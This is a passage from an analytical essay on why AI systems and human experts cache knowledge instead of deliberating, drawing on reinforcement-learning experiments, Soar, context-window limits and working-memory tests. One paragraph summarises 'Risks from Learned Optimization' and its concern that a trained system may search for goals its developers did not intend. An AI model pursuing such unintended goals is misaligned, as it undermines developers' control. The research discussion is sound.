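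Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern in other settings, with moderately limited agents benefiting most. They also conjecture that internal rewards help less as agents' limits ease, and that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's. The experiment supports this in a world where planning eight steps ahead covers everything that matters. Few real tasks have a horizon that short, and an agent whose plans never reach the end of the task would stay in the middle range, where the added reward helped most.

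### When the agent lacks information

The second experiment used the same grid, but the bird could now plan practically without limit and could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It also treated what it could see at each moment as a full description of its situation, so it kept no record of which corridors it had already found empty.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.006 per step, or about 1,200 over the same period. The planning bird had presumably formed a false picture of where food appears and kept acting on it, while moving at random sometimes led to a worm. The reward for novelty raised the average to 0.0745 per step, and the best version weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating. Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that tracked where the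 worm might be, based on the places it had visited since its last meal. It ate 0.1153 per step.

Unlimited planning therefore could not make up for not knowing where the worm was. However, the agent that kept track of its beliefs could not see distant worms either, so part of the novelty-seeking bird's remaining shortfall must have come from poor memory. The layout of the grid lets us separate the effects of sight and memory. A bird that could see every worm would need five or six moves to reach the next one, plus a step to eat it, for an average of 6⅓ steps per worm, or 0.158 worms per step. A bird with perfect memory but no distant sight goes to the wrong corridor first half the time. It needs 8⅔ steps on average, which gives 0.1154 worms per step, almost exactly what Sorg and colleagues measured. A bird without distant sight thus gets at least 27 per cent less food than one that can see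 every worm, however well it remembers and however long it thinks. The novelty-seeking bird could close the rest of the gap by making better use of what it has already seen.

Two further experiments limited the bird's model of the world, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. In the first, the grid had a dark room two squares wide, and the bird could not tell which of the two squares it was on. It kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. In the second experiment, a fan usually blew the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model could not represent the connection between the wind and the worm's position. The bird kept trying to push past the fan when going round would have been quicker. In both experiments, the bird could plan without limit. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being in places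 where its predictions had often been wrong, and a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions so that it would build a model.

| Worms eaten per step | Hidden worms | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent for comparison | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

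In the last two worlds, the right internal reward almost closed the gap, and a reward tuned for one world also worked in the other. The reward tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the world with the fan, and the reward tuned for the fan did as well in the dark room as the one tuned for that room. A rule such as "avoid places where your predictions have been wrong" seems useful to any agent with an imperfect model, whatever the fault.

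In their fifth experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard test in which an agent has to swing a two-jointed arm above a line. The agent learns stored values instead of planning, and the researchers varied how finely it could distinguish the arm's positions. Adding a reward for height helped at every setting except the coarsest. From many starting points, changing the reward improved performance more than letting the agent make finer distinctions.

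These results narrow the conjecture about less bounded agents. In the second, third and fourth experiments, planning no longer limited the birds, but the internal reward still helped greatly because they lacked information, memory or an adequate model. More computation can relieve some of these shortages, since tasks such as keeping track of beliefs take computation as well as memory. Using that extra computation to make longer plans would not have helped.

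Planning further ahead can be harmful when an agent's model is wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a test in which planners looked one, two or four steps ahead with the same faulty model. Errors irrelevant to the decision did no harm at any depth, but relevant errors did more harm the further ahead the planner looked, because each predicted step started from the mistakes of the one before.

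*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a related bound on an agent's loss that allows for such errors. Looking further ahead shrinks the effect of bad stored values but does not remove the effect of bad predictions. In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards are at most 1, and stored values never exceed 10 and are wrong by at most 1. The agent's estimate of the chance of any event on the next step may also be wrong by one percentage point. The bound is then about 2.9 at a depth of ten steps and 1.8 at fifty, and it stays at about 1.8 at greater depths. With perfect predictions, it would be about 0.01 at fifty steps. With the one-point error, only better information or a better model can lower the bound much further beyond that depth.

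## The case that every finite system gains from caching

A planner that looks fifty steps ahead, whether in a brain or a data centre, uses computation that could have gone to another problem. On the second rival view, the pressure to cache therefore comes from scarcity in general, and humans' small working memory and slow neurons are only one example of it. An AI company may have vastly more computation than a person, but it also has more uses for it, and it saves computation whenever a stored answer replaces work it would otherwise repeat.

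### When further thought is worth its cost

The theory of rational metareasoning is the most general form of this view. It treats thinking as an action an agent can choose, and a rational agent thinks further only while the expected gain outweighs the time and effort required. More thought brings a gain only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a planner believes that plan A is worth 10 points and plan B is worth 8. A closer look at B has a one in five chance of showing that B is worth 14 and a four in five chance of showing that it is worth 6.5. The planner would switch and gain 4 points in the first case but keep plan A and gain nothing in the second, so the look is worth 0.8 points on average. If B could not turn out better than 9.5, looking would be worth nothing, however little effort it took.

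As in resource-rational analysis, the planner has to weigh the gain from working on B against what the same computation could achieve elsewhere. If another problem offers a gain of one point for the same effort, the planner should work on that instead, even if electricity is free. Owning more chips doesn't remove this tradeoff unless the owner has run out of other useful things to compute.

Lieder and Griffiths credit AI researchers, including Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, with developing this way of thinking for machines. One of its central ideas is bounded optimality, which a program achieves if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Psychologists later applied the idea to people, but the definition fits any hardware. For most hardware, the best program will presumably contain some stored answers, likely including a quick rule for when to stop thinking.

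### The break-even rule

A simple sum shows when caching pays. Suppose a problem comes up *n* times. Working out the answer costs *c* each time, or *nc* in total. Storing it costs *L* once, and recalling it costs *r* each time, which makes *L* + *nr*. Storing is cheaper when *L* + *nr* is less than *nc*, that is, when

*n* > *L* / (*c* − *r*)

If recall costs as much as deliberation, storing never pays. Otherwise it pays after enough uses, for any agent whose costs are above zero.

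In one invented example, a person needs 10 seconds to work something out, half a second to recall it, and an hour of practice to learn it. Each recall saves 9.5 seconds, so the practice saves as much time as it took after about 380 uses. In a second invented example, it costs 1 cent for a model to work out an answer and a hundredth of a cent to give it directly after $100,000 of extra training. Each direct answer saves 0.99 cents, so the training pays for itself after about 10 million uses.

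Copies of a model share one set of weights, so their uses of a skill add up. This offsets what seems to be a person's much stronger reason to cache. The developer pays $100,000 once, and a million copies justify the expense by using the skill only about ten times each. A million people would each have to practise for an hour and then use the skill 380 times to make up for the practice.

The two cases also suggest that people and models will cache different things. An accountant who meets the same odd problem in one client's books 400 times should memorize the answer. Training a model on it would be wasteful, because no other user will ever ask. The model could still keep a note in a file. If the note costs five cents to write and a tenth of a cent to read, it pays for itself at the sixth use.

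Stored answers can go out of date, so the rule needs a term for mistakes. Let *p* be the extra chance that a stored answer is wrong, compared with a fresh one, and *e* the cost of a mistake. Each use of the cache then costs *r* + *pe*, and the break-even point becomes *L* / (*c* − *r* − *pe*). For the man who knocked out his fireplace on a neighbour's old advice, *r* was very small but *e* was very large. If one in a hundred of the model's stored answers is out of date and a mistake costs 50 cents, the saving per use drops from 0.99 cents to 0.49, and the developer needs about 20 million uses to break even instead of 10 million. If two in a hundred are out of date, caching never breaks even.

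The speed of change matters as well as the rate of error. A model that gets 100,000 such questions a day takes about a hundred days to reach 10 million. If the right answer changes every two months, the developer never gets the money back. Working answers out afresh makes more sense when deliberation takes little computation or when the world changes fast, but only the first relates to how much computation the agent has.

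### Dividing the work between training and run time

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) addresses the related question of how to divide a fixed amount of effort between caching and deliberation. A training process can tune a system's responses in advance, which is caching, or it can produce a system that deliberates by searching for good actions when it runs. The paper examines when training will produce systems that search, because such a system might search for something its developers did not intend.

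They measure both kinds of work in bits, where one bit of optimization cuts the set of remaining options in half. In their model, the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. The training process has *P* bits to spend. It uses *f*(*x*) of them to produce a system that can do *x* bits of search in whatever situation it meets. It spends the rest on tuning responses, and has to spread that over all *N* situations. Each situation therefore gets a total of

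(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the best training process chooses the *x* that makes this largest. The division by *N* applies only to the tuned responses. A system that searches at run time can direct all its effort at the situation in front of it.

A made-up example shows how strongly variety matters. Suppose *P* is 10,000 bits and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so each further bit of search is harder to produce than the last.

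| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from stored responses | Bits per situation from run-time search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

Almost everything comes from the cache when there are ten kinds of situation, and nothing does when there are two hundred. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play in noughts and crosses, but chess and Go have so many positions that the best programs search during the game. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Plants mostly rely on fixed responses, which have to be simple because selection is spread over so many circumstances, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what is happening around them.

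This is an argument against caching in truly novel situations, but not necessarily in others, because the model leaves out the computation that run-time search uses. In the model, the only limit on search after training is a ceiling on *x*. When the training process penalizes slow answers, Hubinger and colleagues expect the opposite result, with more of the work done in advance and stored as rules of thumb. They also observed in 2019 that developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favoured caching.

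Real situations also overlap. Two chess positions may need different moves but the same general judgement about king safety. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague because an environment can be uniform in its broad features and endlessly varied in its details. A system there does best to store the broad features and search over the details, roughly as AlphaGo Zero did.

Scarcity doesn't always favour caching. A route through one long maze takes many instructions to write down, while a general method for searching any maze is short. If storage is scarce, training may favour search over a stored route, even for a single maze. A shortage of time or computation at run time has the opposite effect. A defender of this view therefore has to assume that time or computation is scarce at run time, and that there is enough storage for the answers worth keeping.

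### Soar and the utility problem

Researchers tested caching in a machine long before language models existed. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) described how Soar, a general problem-solving program, could learn from its own work. Soar has a store of rules, each of which suggests something to do when certain conditions hold. When the rules do not settle the next step, Soar makes settling it a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then adds a rule that links the features of the situation that mattered directly to the result. The next time those features appear, Soar can use the rule instead of searching.

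Soar's designers called these rules chunks. Unlike a chunk in chess, which stands for a group of pieces, each rule stands for several steps of work. Soar's working memory had no limit of four or seven items, so any gain from chunks came from saved work.

Soar usually gained a lot from chunking, though not always. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared Soar before and after chunking on eight tasks. Chunking cut the number of actions in every task, by a factor of between 5 and 14. On four tasks, the time Soar spent matching rules to situations fell by a similar factor, and Soar ran five to ten times faster. On the other four, it either ran no faster or slowed down. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, Soar took less than a sixth as many actions, but each took about 25 times as long, so the whole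 task took four times as long.

Five new rules were enough to cause that slowdown, because checking whether a rule applied could take a lot of work. For example, a rule might define two points as connected if a path of a certain length joins them. To apply it, the program has to try every link from the first point, then every link from each of those, and so on. If every point has ten neighbours, a rule about paths of six links can require a million trials, so recalling the answer itself becomes a search. Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting the language in which Soar could write rules, so that none could take long to check. The restriction made some knowledge more awkward to express.

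Such rules were rare. Tambe and colleagues knew of only these four cases among several dozen tasks that people had given Soar. But other learning programs slowed down too, for a more ordinary reason. A program has to check its stored rules at every decision, including those where the rules don't help. A rule that saves ten seconds once in a thousand decisions, but takes a fiftieth of a second to check each time, adds twenty seconds of checking for every ten seconds it saves. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required a rule to save more time in total than the program spent testing whether it applied. Researchers came to call failure to meet this condition the utility problem.

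The problem could appear quickly. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, list programs that slowed down after as few as 9, 20, 52 or 100 problems. To prevent this, Minton's program PRODIGY estimated the value of each rule before keeping it. Of the 69 rules that passed this test in one set of problems, only 19 turned out to be useful.

Kennedy and De Jong also studied long runs of Soar. In three sets of tasks, Soar used only about half of the chunks it stored, and it used between 2 and 25 per cent of them more than ten times. They then had Soar control a simulated tank and delete any chunk it had not used for 5,000 decision cycles. Over 10,000 actions, the version that deleted chunks took significantly less time than the version that kept them all.

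Soar went on learning for longer when its problems were more varied, much as Hubinger and colleagues would expect. There are 169 possible problems in rearranging three toy blocks, and 13 chunks covered them all. Soar had stored its last chunk by the 139th problem in every run, and by the 11th in one. When Bob Doorenbos gave Soar 6,550 message-routing problems, all different, it kept adding chunks at a roughly steady rate and ended with 113,938.

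Soar is good evidence that a machine without human limits can gain from caching, and equally good evidence that the overhead *r* is real and grows if a system stores indiscriminately. Neural networks avoid most of this growth because a network of a given size does about the same arithmetic for each word it produces, however much it has learned, and doesn't have to test its memories one at a time. But a network usually needs more weights to hold much more knowledge, and then every step takes more computation, including steps that don't use the extra knowledge.

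### Effort settings and spending in 2026

Developers of AI systems economize on computation in several ways, which suggests that it is still scarce. Many commercial models have an effort setting that lets the user choose roughly how much reasoning to pay for. Some models decide how long to think about each request, which is metareasoning by a learned rule. Developers also penalize needlessly long reasoning during training, and Hubinger and colleagues expected more precomputed rules of thumb under that condition. Part of the motive is that users dislike waiting, but needless reasoning also uses computation that another customer would have paid for.

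Distillation is an even plainer case of caching. Developers run a reasoning model on many problems, keep the good answers without the working, and train a model to give those answers directly. The original reasoning and the new training together make up *L*, and each later answer given without reasoning takes *r* instead of *c*.

Caching also helps within a single task. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 scored higher and worked more efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, with two settings changed. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available at later steps, and the other compressed the record as it grew. The model could not look up how to play these games, but it could avoid working out the same thing twice.

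Spending on AI has meanwhile risen steeply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. At the hypothetical price of a cent per answer, $2,400 would buy 240,000 answers a day. If one in a hundred of those answers concerned the same recurring problem, a hundred researchers spending at that rate would reach the break-even point of 10 million answers in about six weeks.

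Supply has grown quickly as well. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times over the same year. Demand can grow even faster. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use among its researchers was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It measures use by the amount of text the agents produced, so some of the increase may reflect longer reasoning about each problem rather than more problems.

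### What cheaper computation does to the break-even point

Someone who accepts the break-even rule can still defend the original argument. If deliberation keeps needing fewer resources, *c* falls, each recall saves less, and the break-even point rises until almost nothing is worth storing.

AI prices have fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a slower fall of five to ten times a year.

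Suppose *c* in the model's case falls 13-fold in a year while the other two costs stay the same. The break-even point then rises from 10 million uses to about 150 million. After a second such year, working out the answer costs less than recalling it, so on these assumptions caching is never worthwhile and the reply succeeds completely.

The other costs would not stay the same, however. Giving a direct answer means running the network, and so does every step of deliberation. Training is largely computation as well. Suppose that a direct answer costs *r*, that deliberation takes as much computation as *k* direct answers, and that the training takes as much as *M* of them. The break-even point is then

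*Mr* / (*kr* − *r*) = *M* / (*k* − 1)

and the price of computation has dropped out. In the example *k* is 100 and *M* is a billion, which gives the same 10 million uses as before, whether computation is dear or almost free. Cheaper chips alone leave the break-even point where it was. What moves it is a change in how much deliberation a problem needs compared with how much training it takes to store the answer, and researchers can measure that exchange rate.

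More abundant computation may even lower the break-even point, because developers use it to let models reason for longer. If *k* rises from 100 to 1,000, the training breaks even after about a million uses. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. The price of last year's performance falls, but the best available reasoning can remain expensive, which makes its results the most worth storing.

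Part of the fall in prices may come from caching. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given score has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computation, so cheaper chips explain only some of the fall. Competition and better algorithms must account for some of the rest. But a newer model can also match an older one with less reasoning because its developers have trained more of the answers into its weights. In that case the price is low because somebody has already incurred *L*, not because storing has become pointless.

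The reply still partly holds where storing requires things that don't get cheaper as computation does, such as expert examples or staff who notice when an answer has gone out of date. These raise *M* as chips get cheaper, and leave more problems to deliberation. Training costs for leading models are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). But each new model also stores far more than the last, so the cost of storing any one skill may be falling.

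## The case that AI has memory and speed limits of its own

However much computing power is available, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and do only a limited number of steps before producing its next word. On the third rival view, these limits put AI systems under their own pressure to compress and store information, so they would resemble neither human experts nor a reasoner without limits.

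### The context window and working memory

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents and whatever it has written so far. Its natural counterpart in people seems to be working memory, which is far smaller and holds about four chunks. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* lists windows of about a million tokens for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* equates a million tokens with ten copies of the first Harry Potter book.

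Models also retrieve items differently than people do. Almost all are transformers, networks that draw on earlier text through an operation called attention. For each new token, attention scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. The earlier items do not fade with time, whereas a person who loses an item from working memory has to recall it or look it up.

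However, the earlier positions compete for weight, because the weights add up to one. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) shows that if the relevant position scores Δ higher than each of *K* others, its weight is 1/(1 + *K*e^(−Δ)). When Δ is 10, it gets 96 per cent of the weight among a thousand others, 18 per cent among a hundred thousand and 2 per cent among a million. A longer text therefore makes retrieval harder, but a model can compensate by learning to widen the gap in scores. Keeping the same weight among a million positions as among a thousand takes only about 7 more points of Δ.

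Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare a model's context window with working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the window as a passive buffer, while working memory also selects and updates what it holds. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) argues that the load on a model depends on how many interacting pieces of information it must handle at once. A short puzzle with many constraints could then overload a model whose window is nearly empty. If so, a model's working memory might be quite small, and psychologists already had a test for measuring working-memory size.

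### N-back tests

In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, if the letters are R, T, R, the last one is a match. People have to remember the last *n* letters in order and update the list at every step.

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave the *n*-back task to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. For each *n* from 1 to 3, they used fifty sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. They scored it with d′, which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches and is zero for guessing. ChatGPT's score fell steeply as *n* rose and was around 1 at *n* = 3, the level they had chosen to mark its capacity. People's performance also drops markedly at *n* = 3. The researchers called the two limits "strikingly similar" and suggested that the mechanisms behind them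 might be partly alike. GPT-4 did much better, but they did not test it beyond *n* = 3 because of the expense.

The result is puzzling because all the earlier letters were still in the context window. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had misunderstood the task, and had each model name the letter *n* places back. On 2-back, the four weakest models named the right letter at most 15 per cent of the time, and the one Hu and Lewis examined most closely almost always named the letter one place back. GPT-3.5 was right about half the time. Models at its level tended to start correctly, then drift towards an easier version of the task as their errors built up. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 99 per cent of the time on 2-back. On 10-back, far beyond the point where people usually fail, it still named the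 right letter 72 per cent of the time after seeing worked examples of every easier version.

Misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. Gong tested fifteen open models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and confirmed that nearly all were attempting the right version of the task. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at *n* = 1 to 0.52 at *n* = 6. On 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for 79 per cent of letters that had appeared one place too near or too far back, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches. Yet a simple classifier given the networks' internal activity could identify 95 per cent of these false matches as false. The networks had encoded where the repeated letter was, but this information had little effect on their answers. Blurring the identity of the other letters inside the network raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while focusing attention more sharply raised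 it by only 0.05.

Some psychologists think human working memory fails in the same way, because items interfere with each other when a person tries to use them. If they are right, people and models have more in common than the size of the models' context window suggests. But Gong also trained a tiny two-layer transformer on the task, and its score did not decline up to *n* = 6. The limit in the larger models therefore comes from what they learned, and different training could presumably remove it.

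The answer format may also matter. Gong's models had to respond immediately with a single symbol. Hu and Lewis's models output the earlier letter before indicating whether it matched, which split the problem into two easier steps.

### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can send its results only to higher layers, at the same token or later ones. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it as input. The model therefore has to write out intermediate results for any calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack provides.

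Three Google DeepMind researchers calculated how many steps the stack allows. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted simple operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest path through a network. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they found an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, and a hard question gets no more steps per token than an easy one of the same length. Yudkowsky's estimate of a hundred neural operations for a quick response uses a different unit, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But people and transformers both have to do something else when a problem needs a longer chain of steps.

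The network does a huge number of calculations in parallel, which is enough for many problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concerns problems that nobody can shorten much by adding more parallel calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning a series of actions with uncertain results is one of these problems, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing out steps lifts the restriction for transformers of fixed depth.

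Someone multiplying two long numbers writes down partial results because they would otherwise forget them. For a transformer, writing them down also lets the calculation continue beyond one pass through its layers. The written steps then take up room in the context window, and the model has to read them back accurately.

### Accuracy over long texts

Models do not use all of a long text equally well. The software company Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, grew less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the longer length. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models used evidence in the middle of a text least. People who memorise a list also tend to remember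 its beginning and end best. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, found this pattern in small networks trained on human memory tests, though an older type of network matched people more closely overall than transformers did.

The length of a text affects some abilities far more than others. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested thirty models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Their ability to find a fact stated in the text, known as recall, stayed fairly steady. But between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores fell by as much as 80 per cent on tasks that involved tracking something that changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps, or learning a pattern from examples, which should get easier as the examples accumulate. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other commercial models had almost perfect recall, but on three tracking tasks they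 often did no better than simple guessing strategies.

A person with enough time could solve every tracking task, and the amount to remember doesn't grow with the text. Remembering where three balls are takes no more memory after ten thousand swaps than after ten. The tasks are hard because the chain of swaps is long, and one missed swap can spoil everything after it. Some models tried to write out every swap and ran out of their 16,000-token allowance, but doubling it did little to improve results. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, though a short program could have followed the swaps without error. Their results therefore show what a model can do by reading and writing alone, and an agent that could run code would do better.

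### Chunking built by engineers

Engineers have responded to these limits with several methods that look like chunking. The most basic is the token. Engineers commonly build a vocabulary of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs side by side. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. This resembles automatic chunking in people, and like Smith's renaming of binary digits, it fits more into the same number of places. If a token averages four letters, the window holds four times as much text as it would letter by letter. Reading a given text also takes about a sixteenth as many comparisons, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

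Tokens mainly save computation, so they address a limit that is not much like working memory. Their boundaries are also fixed before training, so a model that becomes expert in chess does not acquire larger chess tokens. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses networks that learn where to divide a text, which would bring them closer to human chunking.

Agents usually deal with a limited context window through compaction, which *CompactionRL* (2026) describes. When little room is left, the agent summarises its work so far, then continues with only the summary and the last few exchanges. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this loses in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, interrupted each one partway, and replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long. They tested twelve models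 as summarisers. The agent then finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. It was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed, so it had little chance to recover from a bad summary.

When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early. Late summaries did the most harm in research tasks, where success fell from 52.9 per cent after an early interruption to 34.6 per cent after a late one. In programming tasks, success rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent, partly because the agent's earlier work was still in its files. With only those files and no history or summary, the agent finished 71.9 per cent of the programming tasks interrupted late.

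Of the three methods, compaction most resembles the way working memory copes with its limit, since the agent has to fit more into a fixed space. But a chess master can break a chunk back down into its individual pieces, while an agent can't recover details that its summary left out. An agent that saves details in files and keeps only the file names in its summary is more like Ericsson and Kintsch's experts, who use cues to retrieve information from long-term memory.

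Robot controllers are limited by speed. In an example from *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), a robot arm needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but the network that controls it takes 76 milliseconds to respond, so the network has to produce at least four commands at a time. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced a method for this, called action chunking, that nearly all large robot controllers now use. But according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the network can't react to anything that happens during a chunk, which may last up to two seconds. Action chunking is more like a practised human movement than like working memory, because the controller is short of time to deliberate.

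Speed is only one reason action chunking works. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained controllers on human demonstrations of ninety simulated tasks. A demonstrator's movement was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, apparently because people take time to react. A controller that computed a new action at every step, but from an old image, did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks, even though it saved no computation. Part of the benefit of chunking therefore came from the slow reactions of the people the robot was copying. The argument about human experts calls for similar caution, because a habit that would make up for a limit may work largely for other reasons.

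### Whether the limits will last

A defender of the original argument can reply that engineers chose these limits and keep loosening them, while a person's limits are nearly fixed for life. SF's long practice with digits did not improve his span for letters. The longest context windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, according to Epoch AI. On two tests, the length of text that the best models could handle with 80 per cent accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

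Those figures make progress look more even than it has been. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a window of a million tokens in 2025, and most leading models still have about the same, so recent gains must come mainly from better use of the window. The limit on steps per token could also disappear if networks passed results from one token to the next internally. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid such designs, because written steps let people check how a model is reasoning.

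Proponents of the third view reply that people give agents longer tasks as windows grow. If windows and tasks both become ten times longer, an agent has to summarise as often as before. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that such compaction is already routine and usually happens long before the window is full, because accuracy falls first. However, some of the crowding is avoidable. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) classed 21.8 per cent of a 4.45-billion-token sample as waste that better management could remove.

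Storing knowledge in a model's weights is more useful when its context window is crowded. Reading a 200,000-token software manual takes up a fifth of a million-token window, space that stays free if the model learned the manual in training. The benefit is smaller if the model can search the manual and read only the page it needs.

Researchers could test which side is right by recording, over several generations of models, how often agents have to summarise during the tasks people actually give them and how much each summary reduces their chance of success. Both figures should fall towards zero if the limits are disappearing, but if longer tasks keep filling the context window, agents will go on summarising about as often however large it gets. Chen and colleagues could not test this, because they chose the points of interruption themselves and their tasks averaged at most 123,000 tokens,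 which would fit easily in a current window.

It is also unclear whether limiting how much a model can see at once makes it behave more like a person. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that people tested hypotheses more systematically than models did. One possible reason was that the models could see all 188 trials, while people had to rely on memory. But when the researchers cut the models' view to as few as 12 trials, most performed worse and, if anything, tested hypotheses less systematically. These models had already finished training, so they had no chance to adapt to the smaller window. A better experiment would train otherwise identical models with small and large windows and check whether the small-window models stored more in their weights.

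## Is working memory the cause? Tests on people

Psychologists can't raise two groups of people with working memories of different sizes and see which group stores more, so they use less direct tests. They can occupy people's working memory with a second task, give them more or less time, or compare people whose capacities already differ.

### What each account predicts

According to step 2 of the argument, experts cache largely because they can hold little in mind and think slowly. This compensation account predicts that people will cache more when their working memory is busy or their time is short. If stored skill makes up for the limits completely, a large working memory should also stop being an advantage once someone becomes an expert.

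The rival account is that experts cache because stored knowledge improves their judgement. A doctor who has treated a thousand rashes remembers how they turned out, which she could not have learned by thinking longer about her current patient. If this is the main reason for caching, she would store just as much with unlimited time and an enormous working memory. She could also use her knowledge to choose which possibilities deserve more thought, so experts should gain at least as much as beginners from extra time.

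*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* suggests another reason to cache. Under the principle in its title, the best description is the shortest one that still fits the data. Short descriptions tend to work better on new cases because they leave out chance details of the old ones. So a simple habit might be useful even to a mind with computation to spare.

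The claim that limits increase caching is much weaker than the claim that they are its only cause. Someone who thinks experts cache mainly to improve their judgment can accept that people also cache more when they are in a hurry. To support the stronger claim, an experiment would have to show that caching largely disappears when the limits are removed.

### Choosing with a second task in mind

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, occupied people's working memory while they played a two-step game. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, used the same game. A player first chooses between two abstract pictures. Each picture leads to its own second pair of pictures 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's pair 30 per cent of the time. The player then chooses from that second pair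 and may win a coin. The chances of winning drift, so the player has to keep adjusting.

A player's next choice after an unusual transition and a win shows which strategy they are using. Suppose a player picks A, lands on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A player who plans will pick B next, because B is more likely to lead back to that pair, while a player who relies on a stored record of which first choices have led to wins will pick A again. Psychologists call the first strategy model-based and the second model-free. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that the model-free strategy takes little computation because it looks up stored values in a table, but it adapts slowly when circumstances change.

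Otto and colleagues found that a demanding second task made people rely more on the model-free strategy. Economides and colleagues repeated this with 22 people, who had to remember two numbers while making the first choice. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (pure planning), the second task lowered their average score by 0.12 on the first day.

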